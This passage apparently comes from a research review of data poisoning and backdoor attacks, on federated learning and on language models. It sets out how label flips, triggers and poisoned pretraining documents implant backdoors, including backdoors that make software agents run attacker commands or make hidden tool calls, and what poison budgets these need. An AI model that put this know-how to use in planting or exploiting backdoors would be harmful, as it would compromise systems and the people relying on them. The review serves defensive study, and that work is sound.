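The choice of model can matter as much as the data. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares eight types of model under label flipping without outlier detection. When the attack lasted throughout training, recall fell from 86.8% to 61.9% for multinomial logistic regression, from 94.5% to 88.1% for a convolutional network, and only from 97.2% to 96.6% for an LSTM, a network designed for sequences.

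*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, 2025) used network traffic data, poisoned one client in ten throughout, and varied how much of that client's data was altered. Flipping labels had no significant effect on the server's accuracy, while changing features was subtler and more effective. Nowroozi attributes the weakness of label flipping to the server's ability to detect it. The low limit on ρ may also contribute, because one of ten equal-sized clients can't corrupt more than 10% of the data.

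*BRFID* (2026) uses a similar design with three clients and CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. Each client trains 100 decision trees, and the combined detector is a forest of 300. One client flips a varying fraction of its labels, so its trees learn to treat attack traffic as benign.

The flip budget may stop mattering in a forest like this once all of a poisoned client's trees vote the wrong way, because further flips on that client change nothing. Suppose the forest decides by majority vote and all 100 poisoned trees call a certain attack benign. The forest then detects the attack only if more than 150 of the 200 honest trees do, which raises the required share of honest trees from half to three quarters. If the attacker poisons another client as well, the 200 poisoned trees outvote the remaining 100 and the forest misses the attack.

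### Fine-tuning a model that already works

In their sketch-recognition experiments in October 2026, Perifanis and Pavlidis started from a network that already recognised 97.7% of the test drawings. Ten clients trained its 12,810-parameter last layer for 50 rounds. Every client took part in every round, and the server weighted each client by its number of examples.

In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they chose 20% of their samples from classes other than donut, added a small white pattern (the trigger) to a corner of each and labelled them as donuts. The success rates below are the share of clean circles classified as donuts for label flipping and the share of images with the trigger classified as donuts for the backdoor. Without an attack, these rates were 0.6% and 0.4%.

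| Malicious clients | Share of all examples they hold, k | Share of those with flipped labels, b | Share of all circles relabelled | Success of flips | Success of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 21.0% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 4.8% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 100% | 97.8% | 54.7% |

Label flipping worked better with three malicious clients than with five. The researchers picked the malicious clients at random for each run, and the three happened to hold most of the circles. The five held more data overall but few circles, so they flipped only a third as many labels.

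Perifanis and Pavlidis say most of the circles had to be relabelled because averaging here comes close to training on all the clients' data together. Even with 64.3% of circles relabelled, the attack succeeded on only 12.6% of test images, though this rate was still rising slowly after 50 rounds. One reason for the low rate may be that the clients held unusually difficult drawings, while the test circles were ordinary. The network had also been trained on 403 of the 500 test circles, with correct labels, before the federated stage began.

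These results differ sharply from those of Tolpegin and colleagues, in which false labels on 40% of dogs reduced dog recall to zero. In that 2020 study, clients trained an entire network from scratch, and a single round could contain mostly malicious clients. In the 2026 study, the attacker could change only the last layer, and every round had the same mix of clients, so the attacker could not exploit a round with an unusually high share of malicious ones. Dogs and cats may also be harder to tell apart than circles and donuts.

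The backdoor grew stronger with every increase in the number of malicious clients, because each malicious client added the trigger to the same share of its data and honest clients had no correctly labelled drawings with the trigger to counteract it. Honest clients did have correctly labelled circles, which counteracted the label flips. Final clean accuracy was never more than 0.8 points below that of the run without a backdoor, so it was of little use for detecting the attack. The backdoor remained incomplete even when every client was malicious, probably because the frozen part of the network had never learned to detect the trigger.

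Perifanis and Pavlidis repeated the attacks with FLTrust, a robust rule for servers that have some clean data. The server trained a copy of the last layer on 1,000 trusted drawings, then gave more weight to clients whose updates pointed in a similar direction to its own and scaled all updates to the same length. With 30% of clients malicious, FLTrust reduced the success rate of flips from 12.6% to 0.8% and of the backdoor from 21.9% to 1.8%, but it barely helped when all clients were malicious.

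Light poisoning and unusual data are also hard to tell apart from the trust scores. When only one client was malicious, it averaged 0.23, compared with 0.39 for the honest clients. It had flipped just 31 of about 1,200 labels, so its other data were probably unusual in some way. The five lightly poisoned clients in the 50% run averaged 0.29 and kept 39.8% of the total weight. Each setting had only one run and one random choice of malicious clients, so small differences between these scores are weak evidence.

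### What "10% of clients" means

With equal datasets and full participation, an attacker that controls 10% of clients has k = 10%. With unequal datasets, k depends on which clients the attacker controls. Suppose one hospital has 50,000 records and nine others have 5,000 each. Controlling the large hospital gives access to 53% of the records, while controlling a small one gives access to 5.3%.

The server's weighting decides how much this matters. If it weights clients by size, 5,000 flipped labels have the same total weight whether they fill a small hospital's dataset or make up a tenth of the large one's. If it gives every client the same weight, filling the small hospital shifts a tenth of the average, while putting the same flips in the large hospital has only a tenth of that effect. An attacker with a fixed number of flips should then target small clients, provided the false labels do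 similar harm wherever they are. (This calculation assumes that each client sends a single gradient.)

Class mixes can matter even more. In the fine-tuning experiment, one group of three clients, half the total, held 21.4% of the circles, while a different group of three held 64.3%. In the extreme case that Peng and colleagues tested, one client in ten held every training image of a class. For a targeted attack, the relevant measure is therefore the share of the targeted class that the attacker can relabel, which experiments should report alongside the number of malicious clients.

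An attacker's influence also depends on which rounds its clients join. Five malicious clients out of 50 hold 10% of the data but can provide 90% of the updates if the attacker controls when they are available. A client that drops out before the last rounds may have little lasting influence, however much data it holds.

### Why most experiments can't separate access from flips

Experiments usually fix how heavily each malicious client poisons its data and then increase the number of malicious clients. A recent example is *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which used industrial photographs, such as pictures of steel defects. The researchers trained a generator to create images that resemble one class but carry the label of another. The server picked ten of 20 clients per round, and from round 50 the malicious clients trained only on poisoned samples. With 40% of clients malicious, the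 attack succeeded on an average of 84% of the targeted images across three data sets, and overall accuracy fell by less than 9 percentage points.

When Liu and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients, the attack became more successful. But b was always 100%, so k and ρ rose together and their effects can't be separated. The same is true of Tolpegin's experiments, where ρ is always k/10, and of the 2026 backdoor, where it is always k/5.

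Few experiments compare different combinations of k and b at the same ρ. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) has a suitable design, in which five organisations learn to recognise device models from how long they take to run code. The attacker poisons 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data at one, two or three of them. If the organisations hold equal amounts of data, four values of ρ occur twice:

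- 10%, from half the data at one organisation or a quarter at two.
- 15%, from three quarters at one or a quarter at three.
- 20%, from all the data at one or half at two.
- 30%, from three quarters at two or half at three.

The paper concludes that plain averaging is not robust, and uses the grid mainly to compare aggregation rules. Its attack replaces each label with one of the three wrong labels, chosen at random. If each client sent a single gradient, these flips should on average do equal harm within each pair.

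Longer local training could break this equality. With half its labels flipped, an organisation still has the right label on 50% of examples and each wrong label on about 17%, so its local model can learn the right answer. With 75% flipped, all four labels are equally common, so the data don't indicate which is right. With 100% flipped, the right label never appears, and the local model learns to avoid it. Concentrating a ρ of 20% in one organisation therefore produces one systematically wrong model, while splitting it between two produces two that are mostly right but less confident. It isn't obvious which does more harm after averaging.

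In a review of intrusion detection, Merzouk (2024) describes a backdoor study in which Nguyen and colleagues varied both the share of poisoned data and the share of poisoned clients, using traffic from 46 internet-connected devices. The attacker sent malicious traffic from compromised devices to clients that collect data from many devices, without taking over any client. This is a realistic way to poison part of a client's dataset. Merzouk's own experiments instead varied the total number of clients, the number of malicious ones and the features used as a trigger.

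| Study | Clients | Write access k | Local budget b | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs relabelled as cats | 50, similar data, 5 per round | 2–50% | Fixed at about 10% | Recall falls by 8 points at k = 10% and 69 at k = 40% |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis, label flips | 10, differing data | 10–100% | 3–21%, set by the clients' class mixes | 13% success with 64% of circles relabelled, no effect with 21% |
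| Perifanis and Pavlidis, backdoor | 10, differing data | 10–100% | Fixed at 20% | 22% success at k = 34%, 55% at k = 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20, 10 per round | Varied, usually 40% | Fixed at 100% | 84% average success at k = 40% |
| Nowroozi, label flips | 10 | Fixed at about 10% | Varied | No significant effect on server accuracy |
| *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* | 5 | 20%, 40%, 60% | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | Plain averaging is not robust |

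The heat map of El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi is a rare recent result in which both quantities vary, but it has no fixed set of poisoned clients. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues would be a good place to fill this gap. It runs 15 attacks and 17 defences in one code base, with several federated training methods and levels of heterogeneity, because earlier studies had used inconsistent settings. However, its label flips target a chosen class, while most of its forged updates aim to disrupt training in general, so comparing the two by overall accuracy would make label flipping look weaker than it is.

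A small change to the 2020 experiment would test the split directly. To mislabel 500 of the 5,000 dogs, the attacker could relabel all 100 dogs on each of five clients, or ten dogs on each of the 50 clients. If the server picks five clients per round, spreading the flips across all 50 clients mislabels about 10% of the dogs in every round. If the flips are concentrated on five clients, the mislabeled share is zero in 58% of rounds, 20% in 35% of rounds, and at least 40% in the remaining 7%.

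If the harm within a round grows faster than the share of false labels, as the results for whole training runs suggest, the concentrated placement should do more harm on average. But it would be less reliable, because the server might pick only honest clients for the last round. An attacker with only one attempt might therefore prefer to spread its flips.

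## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples decides the outcome

A budget of poisoned examples can be given as a number or as a share of the training set. The two are interchangeable when the training set's size is fixed, as it was in the CIFAR-10 simulations, but not when it grows. An attack that must poison 0.1% of the data needs 10,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 10 million and 10 million in a corpus of 10 billion. If an attack needs 250 documents whatever the corpus size, the larger corpus is no harder to poison.

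Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters more depends largely on the attacker's goal. For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples usually predicts success better than their share does. For attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy, the share matters more. Under federated averaging, the share matters even for backdoors, because adding honest clients dilutes the poisoned updates in each round.

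### Backdoors from labels alone

In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed that false labels alone can plant a backdoor, whereas most backdoor attacks put the trigger into training examples. Their attacker trains its own backdoored models in the usual way, then looks for false labels that make training on unaltered images follow a similar course. In the main experiment, on CIFAR-10, the backdoor made a model classify trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the image. With 1,000 false labels among 50,000 (2%), the backdoor worked on 99.4% of the test images with the pattern, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%.

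The result depends heavily on the trigger and the network. The table gives success rates in per cent for ResNet-32 and VGG, two image classifiers.

| False labels (share of all labels) | 150 (0.3%) | 500 (1%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,500 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave pattern, ResNet-32 | 12.4 | 87.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Wave pattern, VGG | 2.3 | 21.4 | 48.0 | 69.5 |
| Three altered pixels, ResNet-32 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 29.9 |

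Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 false labels and reached 99.7% with the wave pattern. With a small black-and-white patch as the trigger, they reached only 32.4%, compared with the 99.9% that Jha and colleagues had published. This may be partly because the original trigger put a patch in every corner, while Dey and Islam's changed nine pixels in total.

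A budget of 3% can also cover a much larger share of the relevant data. Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 false labels were given to trucks, so the attacker had mislabelled about a quarter of that class. The attacker chose which labels to flip from the whole training set (k = 100%, b = 3%), and planting a backdoor with random flips took roughly ten times as many. Wide access helped because it let the attacker choose which labels to flip, as in El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's experiment.

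These experiments can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share, since CIFAR-10 stayed the same size throughout. Adding clean data might well weaken this attack, because no training image contains the trigger, so the correctly labelled trucks counteract the mislabelled ones.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean data directly. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes, 600 million and 2 billion, on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents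 at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a clear success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack was no weaker on the largest model.

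In most of these runs, however, the larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned samples. The runs with half and double the text vary the amount of data independently of model size, but only over a fourfold range.

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dataset sizes with the model held fixed. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the extra clean data were harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests with a proper refusal always equalled the number of poisoned examples. Adding more refusals instead would have been a harder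 test of the attack.

A third set of runs resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

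### Why clean text may leave a trigger alone

The number of poisoned samples could matter more than their share, as an example with a single weight illustrates. Suppose a weight in logistic regression multiplies a feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for this weight is zero on every clean example. Each poisoned example in a batch of B moves the weight by roughly η/B at first, where η is the learning rate, so 250 of them move it by roughly 250η/B over one pass through the data. Making the corpus a thousand times larger with clean data only adds batches that don't change the weight.

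A language model has no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean training can gradually undo the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this when they planted the language-switch backdoor and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor's success rate declined slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. If a backdoor fades between one poisoned example and the next, both the spacing of those examples and their share of the training data affect the outcome.

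### How large the constant is

Other fine-tuning studies also find a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, but at very different levels. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to begin their reply to harmful requests with "Sure" when a trigger appeared. The rate of such replies rose to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, and the trend was similar for data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained only a small set of added parameters. A reliable backdoor needed at least 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no more than 15 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

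*SilentCall* (2026), which taught a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, needed far more poisoned examples. Its 161 runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when poison made up almost half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. This is good evidence that a high share can't make up for too few poisoned examples, but weaker evidence that a low share doesn't weaken the attack. The clean data varied only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so poison was at least 19% of the total in runs at the 750-example threshold.

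In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They asked whether poisoned pretraining text could make a finished software agent run a command chosen by the attacker, even after three further stages of training on clean data. The table shows how often the backdoor survived when the trigger was a rare string. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

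| Model | Training text | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The success rate was also 0% at all three model sizes with 250 poisoned documents and a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. With the same trigger and 0.1% of the text poisoned, about 500,000 documents, the success rate in the largest model averaged 92.7%.

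The column for 50,000 documents fits neither a constant number nor a constant share, but each cell comes from a single run. When Hu and colleagues repeated the rare-string attack on the largest model at a 0.1% share, the three runs ended at rates between 3.8% and 20%. Because identical set-ups can differ this much, the column is a poor test of either rule.

The experiment does show that 250 documents, enough for gibberish, were far too few for this behaviour. Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors without any later safety training, and had said that more complex behaviours might need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to applying the figure to data theft, and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier systems.

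However, larger models may be easier to poison. With 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens poisoned, the naturally occurring trigger succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model and 51.9% in the middle one. If larger models continue to learn rare associations more readily, that could offset some of the dilution from their larger training sets.

Counting documents that contain the trigger can also miss an attack entirely. Hu and colleagues point to *Winter Soldier*, a 2026 paper by Bouaziz, Videau and others on indirect poisoning. In this attack, a model learns to respond to a secret prompt that never appears in the training text, so a filter that searches for the trigger would find nothing.

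### General accuracy depends on the share

When an attacker wants to lower accuracy in general, clean examples directly counteract the poisoned ones. Suppose a model has one parameter, each honest example pulls it towards 0 and each poisoned one towards 1, and the loss is half the squared distance. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned, training settles at ε, and the loss on honest data is ε²/2. With 250 poisoned examples among 10,000, the parameter ends at 0.025. With 250 among 100,000, it ends at 0.0025, and the loss on honest data is a hundred times smaller.

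In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that harm generally grows with ε² if the loss is smooth enough and clean training ends at a well-defined minimum. In their own language models, however, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

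They trace such exponents to data in which a few rare examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out poison but also discards useful data, and the best limit depends on ε. In a regression model they solve exactly, a number q sets how quickly extreme values become rare. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in step with the data, and 2 − 2/q when data far outnumber features.

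For q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the training set grows tenfold, the harm falls by a factor of about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second, compared with 100 under the smooth rule. Dilution therefore protects accuracy in all three cases, but at very different rates. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that applying this regression result to real language models remains a hypothesis.

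Dilution also lowers Zheng and colleagues' limit on the effect of label flips under plain averaging, because that limit is proportional to ρ.

On a very small data set, even one flip is a large share of the labels. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) tested a graph neural network, which classifies each node of a network using its neighbours as well as its own features. Their example had 93 nodes in three classes, with only 19 labels for training. They tried every single flip and kept the most damaging one. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten ways of dividing the nodes.

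That flip changed 5.3% of the training labels. The test set had 55 nodes, so a 17-point drop amounts to about nine more errors. On the full graph, where 5% of the labels meant about seven flips, one of the paper's stronger attacks still left accuracy near 80%. The share alone doesn't determine the damage either, though an attacker can't search a larger graph as exhaustively, so the attack may have missed worse flips.

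### How federated averaging dilutes a backdoor

In a federation with a fixed number of rounds, adding honest clients reduces how far the poisoned examples move the single trigger weight. Suppose there are n clients with m examples each, one client holds 250 poisoned examples, and every client sends one gradient per round. Each round then moves the weight by about 250η/(nm) at first, so doubling n by adding honest clients halves this movement. In a single pass over a central data set, extra clean data don't reduce the total movement because they add training steps. Extra clients add no rounds unless the operator trains for longer.

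Client sampling leaves the average push unchanged but gives the backdoor time to fade between the poisoned client's appearances. If the server picks 10 of 1,000 clients per round, a given client appears about once in 100 rounds. If each honest round erased 1% of the backdoor's remaining effect, 37% would be left after 99 rounds, compared with less than 1% if each round erased 5%.

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, found this kind of fading even when the attacker could forge updates. The attacker made 100 of 20,000 contributions, at random moments in the first 500 rounds. By the end of training, an attack from earlier work succeeded on 20% of test inputs, while one designed to withstand later honest updates succeeded on 60%. Forged updates can also overcome dilution. In *BackFed* (2025), a tenth of the clients used model replacement, which enlarges a malicious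 update until it outweighs the others. A client that only trains on poisoned data can't enlarge its update this way. With model replacement, the success rate stayed above 95% for 200 rounds after the attack ended.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) models how a backdoor builds up and fades when trainers take turns instead of averaging their updates. A backdoor needs a certain number of malicious steps to take hold. In the attacker's best case, the honest steps in between undo none of the backdoor's progress, and in the worst case each one erases all of it.

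If the attacker needs three steps and holds 10% of the turns, it waits 30 steps on average in the best case and 1,110 in the worst. With 1% of the turns, those averages rise to 300 and about a million. Both examples could have the same number of malicious trainers, with ten times as many trainers in total in the second. When honest training erases a backdoor quickly, adding honest trainers can therefore delay the attacker far more than proportionally.

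### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested data poisoning without malicious clients. Ten honest clients fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions, and some clients had unknowingly picked up poisoned examples from outside sources. The clients had similar data, and the server used plain averaging for 100 rounds. The values of ρ below assume data sets of equal size.

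| Affected clients | Poisoned share on each | Global corruption rate ρ | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | above 70% |

Spreading the poison over all ten clients did about as well as putting twice as much on four of them. The comparison is rough because the figures are approximate and come from separate series of runs, but few others bear directly on how to divide a budget. Better selection can't explain the result, because nobody picked the poisoned examples for their effect. Each client trained on all its data before sending an update, so a heavily poisoned client may have learned the backdoor early and gained little from its remaining poisoned examples. With the poison spread over ten clients, fewer of the examples would be redundant.

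The 2% figure is not a general threshold. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), which also used ten clients with similar data, the backdoor began to appear at about 2% and became pronounced only near 10%. Other studies start with much higher shares. In *FedGraph* (2026), up to four of ten clients each poison half their data, which amounts to up to about 20% of the total, and also manipulate their updates.

None of these experiments kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding honest clients, so whether a constant number could be enough in a federation remains untested. The result in Zhao and colleagues' first row, where only one client had poisoned data, suggests that it would not be. A tenth of that client's data was poisoned, five times the rate that worked when every client had poisoned data, but averaging with nine clean clients prevented the backdoor.

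Robust aggregation strengthened that protection only while most clients were clean. Krum (a close relative of Multi-Krum) and FreqFed (which analyses the frequency components of updates) kept attack success near zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but both failed once most clients did.

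## How much access attackers can get in practice

In laboratory attacks, the attacker often controls 10% of the clients or more. Some attack papers assume 25%, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could plausibly control that many, and that plain averaging works well against the number an attacker could control. Later papers dispute both claims.

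### What control of a phone costs

An attacker who wants to forge updates needs deep control of each device. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider three ways to get it: buying phones at about $25 each and unlocking them, paying for access to a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that security software has missed, or hijacking a popular app and breaking into phones through it. At $25 each, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost more than $6 billion.

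The attacker must then keep evading antivirus software and Android's checks for tampering, and may need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Someone who controls that many phones could also steal bank logins or demand ransoms, which would pay better than poisoning a keyboard model. An insider at the app's developer might reach more than 10% of clients, but would probably also control the server and so not need to pose as a client.

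Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.01% of clients for forged updates. For data poisoning they put it at 0.1%, because the attacker doesn't have to break into the training software. For Gboard, 0.1% of installations is still a million phones. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

### How often a compromised phone takes part

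If a share M of all clients is compromised and the server picks n clients at random for each round, a round includes at least one compromised client with probability 1 − (1 − M)ⁿ. The largest round in the table, 5,000 clients, is the upper figure Shejwalkar and colleagues give for production systems.

| Compromised share of all clients | 100 clients per round | 1,000 per round | 5,000 per round |
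|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

Larger rounds include compromised clients more often but give each one less weight. Under plain averaging, these effects roughly cancel for label flipping but not for forged updates, because a single one is enough to ruin the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference except to forged updates under plain averaging.

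Random selection also makes it hard to attack in consecutive rounds. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, point out that if the server picks a tenth of the clients each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being picked for five particular consecutive rounds. To be 99% sure of having at least four malicious clients among ten picked from 100, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100. Experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round can therefore depend on much more access than they appear to.

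### What plain averaging withstood

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these low rates on three data sets. They divided FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, among 34,000 clients and picked 50 per round. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000, and picked 25 per round for each. The data poisoner could flip every label on the clients it controlled and add noisy copies of their examples, which gave each compromised client 20,000 to 50,000 false examples. Honest clients held about 20 to 50 examples each.

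The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Forged updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures need some caution because the same paper later reports a loss on FEMNIST of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for forged updates, which reverses the order of the two attacks. Also, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the last CIFAR-10 figure must come from a different setup. Still, the loss from data poisoning is 5 points or less in both sets of figures.

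The results for forged updates depend heavily on how the researchers measured accuracy. They recorded the highest accuracy in any round, but they also report that one forged update under plain averaging stops all further learning. On FEMNIST at 0.01%, the server would first pick a compromised client after about 200 rounds on average, and would pick at least one during the 500 rounds in about 92% of runs. The reported accuracy probably describes the best model from before the first forged update. An operator who tests every round's model and keeps the best would lose only a few points of accuracy, but an operator who deploys the last model might get a useless one.

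This is much less of a problem for label flips, which can't ruin an average over many updates in one step. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the realistic limit on a client's poisoned data at 100 times the average amount of data an honest client holds. At that limit, data poisoning had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with 1% of clients compromised.

In their set-up, however, the server doesn't know how much data each client holds. A server that weights clients by the number of examples they report would be more exposed. If 0.1% of clients each reported 100 times the usual number, they would hold about 9% of the total weight.

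Plain averaging is still the usual choice. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. All of them offer plain averaging, but only three list a robust aggregation rule.

Since the earlier experiments covered only attacks on overall accuracy, Chen and colleagues tested backdoors. They simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, with ten taking part in each round. Clients joined at random, some had slow devices or dropped connections, and the attacker could not enlarge its updates.

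When clients participated at random, several backdoors that had worked almost everywhere under idealised conditions became unreliable. On Texas100, a data set of tabular records, one attack remained effective, while three others stayed weak at every share of malicious clients. On Purchase100, one attack reached a high success rate at a certain share, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and on two text data sets. Random participation therefore weakens backdoors, but it doesn't provide the broad protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues found for overall accuracy.

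### Fake clients

An attacker may be able to create its own clients instead of breaking into other people's phones. Replying to Shejwalkar and colleagues, Cao and Gong (2022) argue in *MPAF* that an attacker can use free Android emulators to run many fake clients on one computer. The attacker fully controls these emulated phones and doesn't have to hide from a phone owner's security software.

Cao and Gong's fake clients hold no genuine data. Each one uses the current shared model to calculate a hugely enlarged update that pulls the model towards random parameters. With 1,000 genuine clients, adding just ten fake ones reduced accuracy under plain averaging to the level of random guessing on all three data sets. Adding 100 lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 points even under the trimmed mean. The attack on the trimmed mean worked about equally well whether the server picked all the clients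 or 1% of them per round.

They also object to judging security by typical runs. A compromised client can do lasting damage if the server happens to pick it near the end of training, even if that is unlikely. For forged updates under plain averaging, this worst case isn't always rare. With 100 clients per round and 0.1% of clients compromised, at least one of the last ten rounds would include a compromised client 63% of the time. At 0.01%, the figure is 9.5%.

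In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) estimate what each of the two kinds of access costs. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 has the target app and genuine data, so a compromised client costs $100 and a fake one $1. They also test a mixed attack, in which the attacker trains an image generator on data from a few compromised clients and uses the generated images to design better forged updates. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with median aggregation when a fifth of all clients are malicious.

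| Attacker's clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

A little genuine data made the fake clients almost as harmful as compromised ones, at a small fraction of the price. These prices are assumptions, and the actual prices depend on the app. If most hijacked phones already had the app, a compromised client would cost much less than $100. Shejwalkar's $25 phone would also be cheaper, if the attacker could put suitable data on it.

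All these attacks forge updates, but a fake client could also train on mislabelled data. The attacker writes the client's whole data set, so the local flip budget is 100%. Fake clients also enlarge the federation instead of replacing honest members. Adding 100 fake clients to a federation of 1,000 gives the attacker 9.1% of the clients, whereas compromising 100 existing clients would give 10%.

The price per client matters only if the operator lets the fake clients in. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume production systems keep them out, and argue that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it adopts federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that nobody could add fake clients to Gboard or Siri on a large scale, but think applications built on third-party software may be vulnerable. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round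 Consistency* (2024), by contrast, gives Google's next-word prediction as an example of a system that an attacker could join with phones simulated on a laptop.

None of these papers reports an attempt to enrol fake phones in a production system, which would settle the question. Scale also matters. A laptop might be enough to attack a small app, but hardly enough to simulate 1% of Gboard's clients, since 1% of a billion clients would be about ten million phones.

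### Malware that needs no coordination

In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) accept many of the objections to attacks that use botnets or fake clients. Many attacks need about 20% of the clients, or 200,000 devices in a federation of a million, and those devices must exchange information to send matching updates. Firewalls may detect the traffic, phones drop out unpredictably, and the server that directs the botnet is a single point of failure. Fake clients avoid some of these problems but have to pass the federation operator's identity checks.

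Mouri and colleagues propose malware that works independently on each phone. It would recognise federated training and alter the phone's update using only that phone's data and the shared models it had received. As precedents they cite Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that malware can spread quietly and pick its targets, but none of the three poisoned a federated model, and the paper's attack on Gboard is hypothetical.

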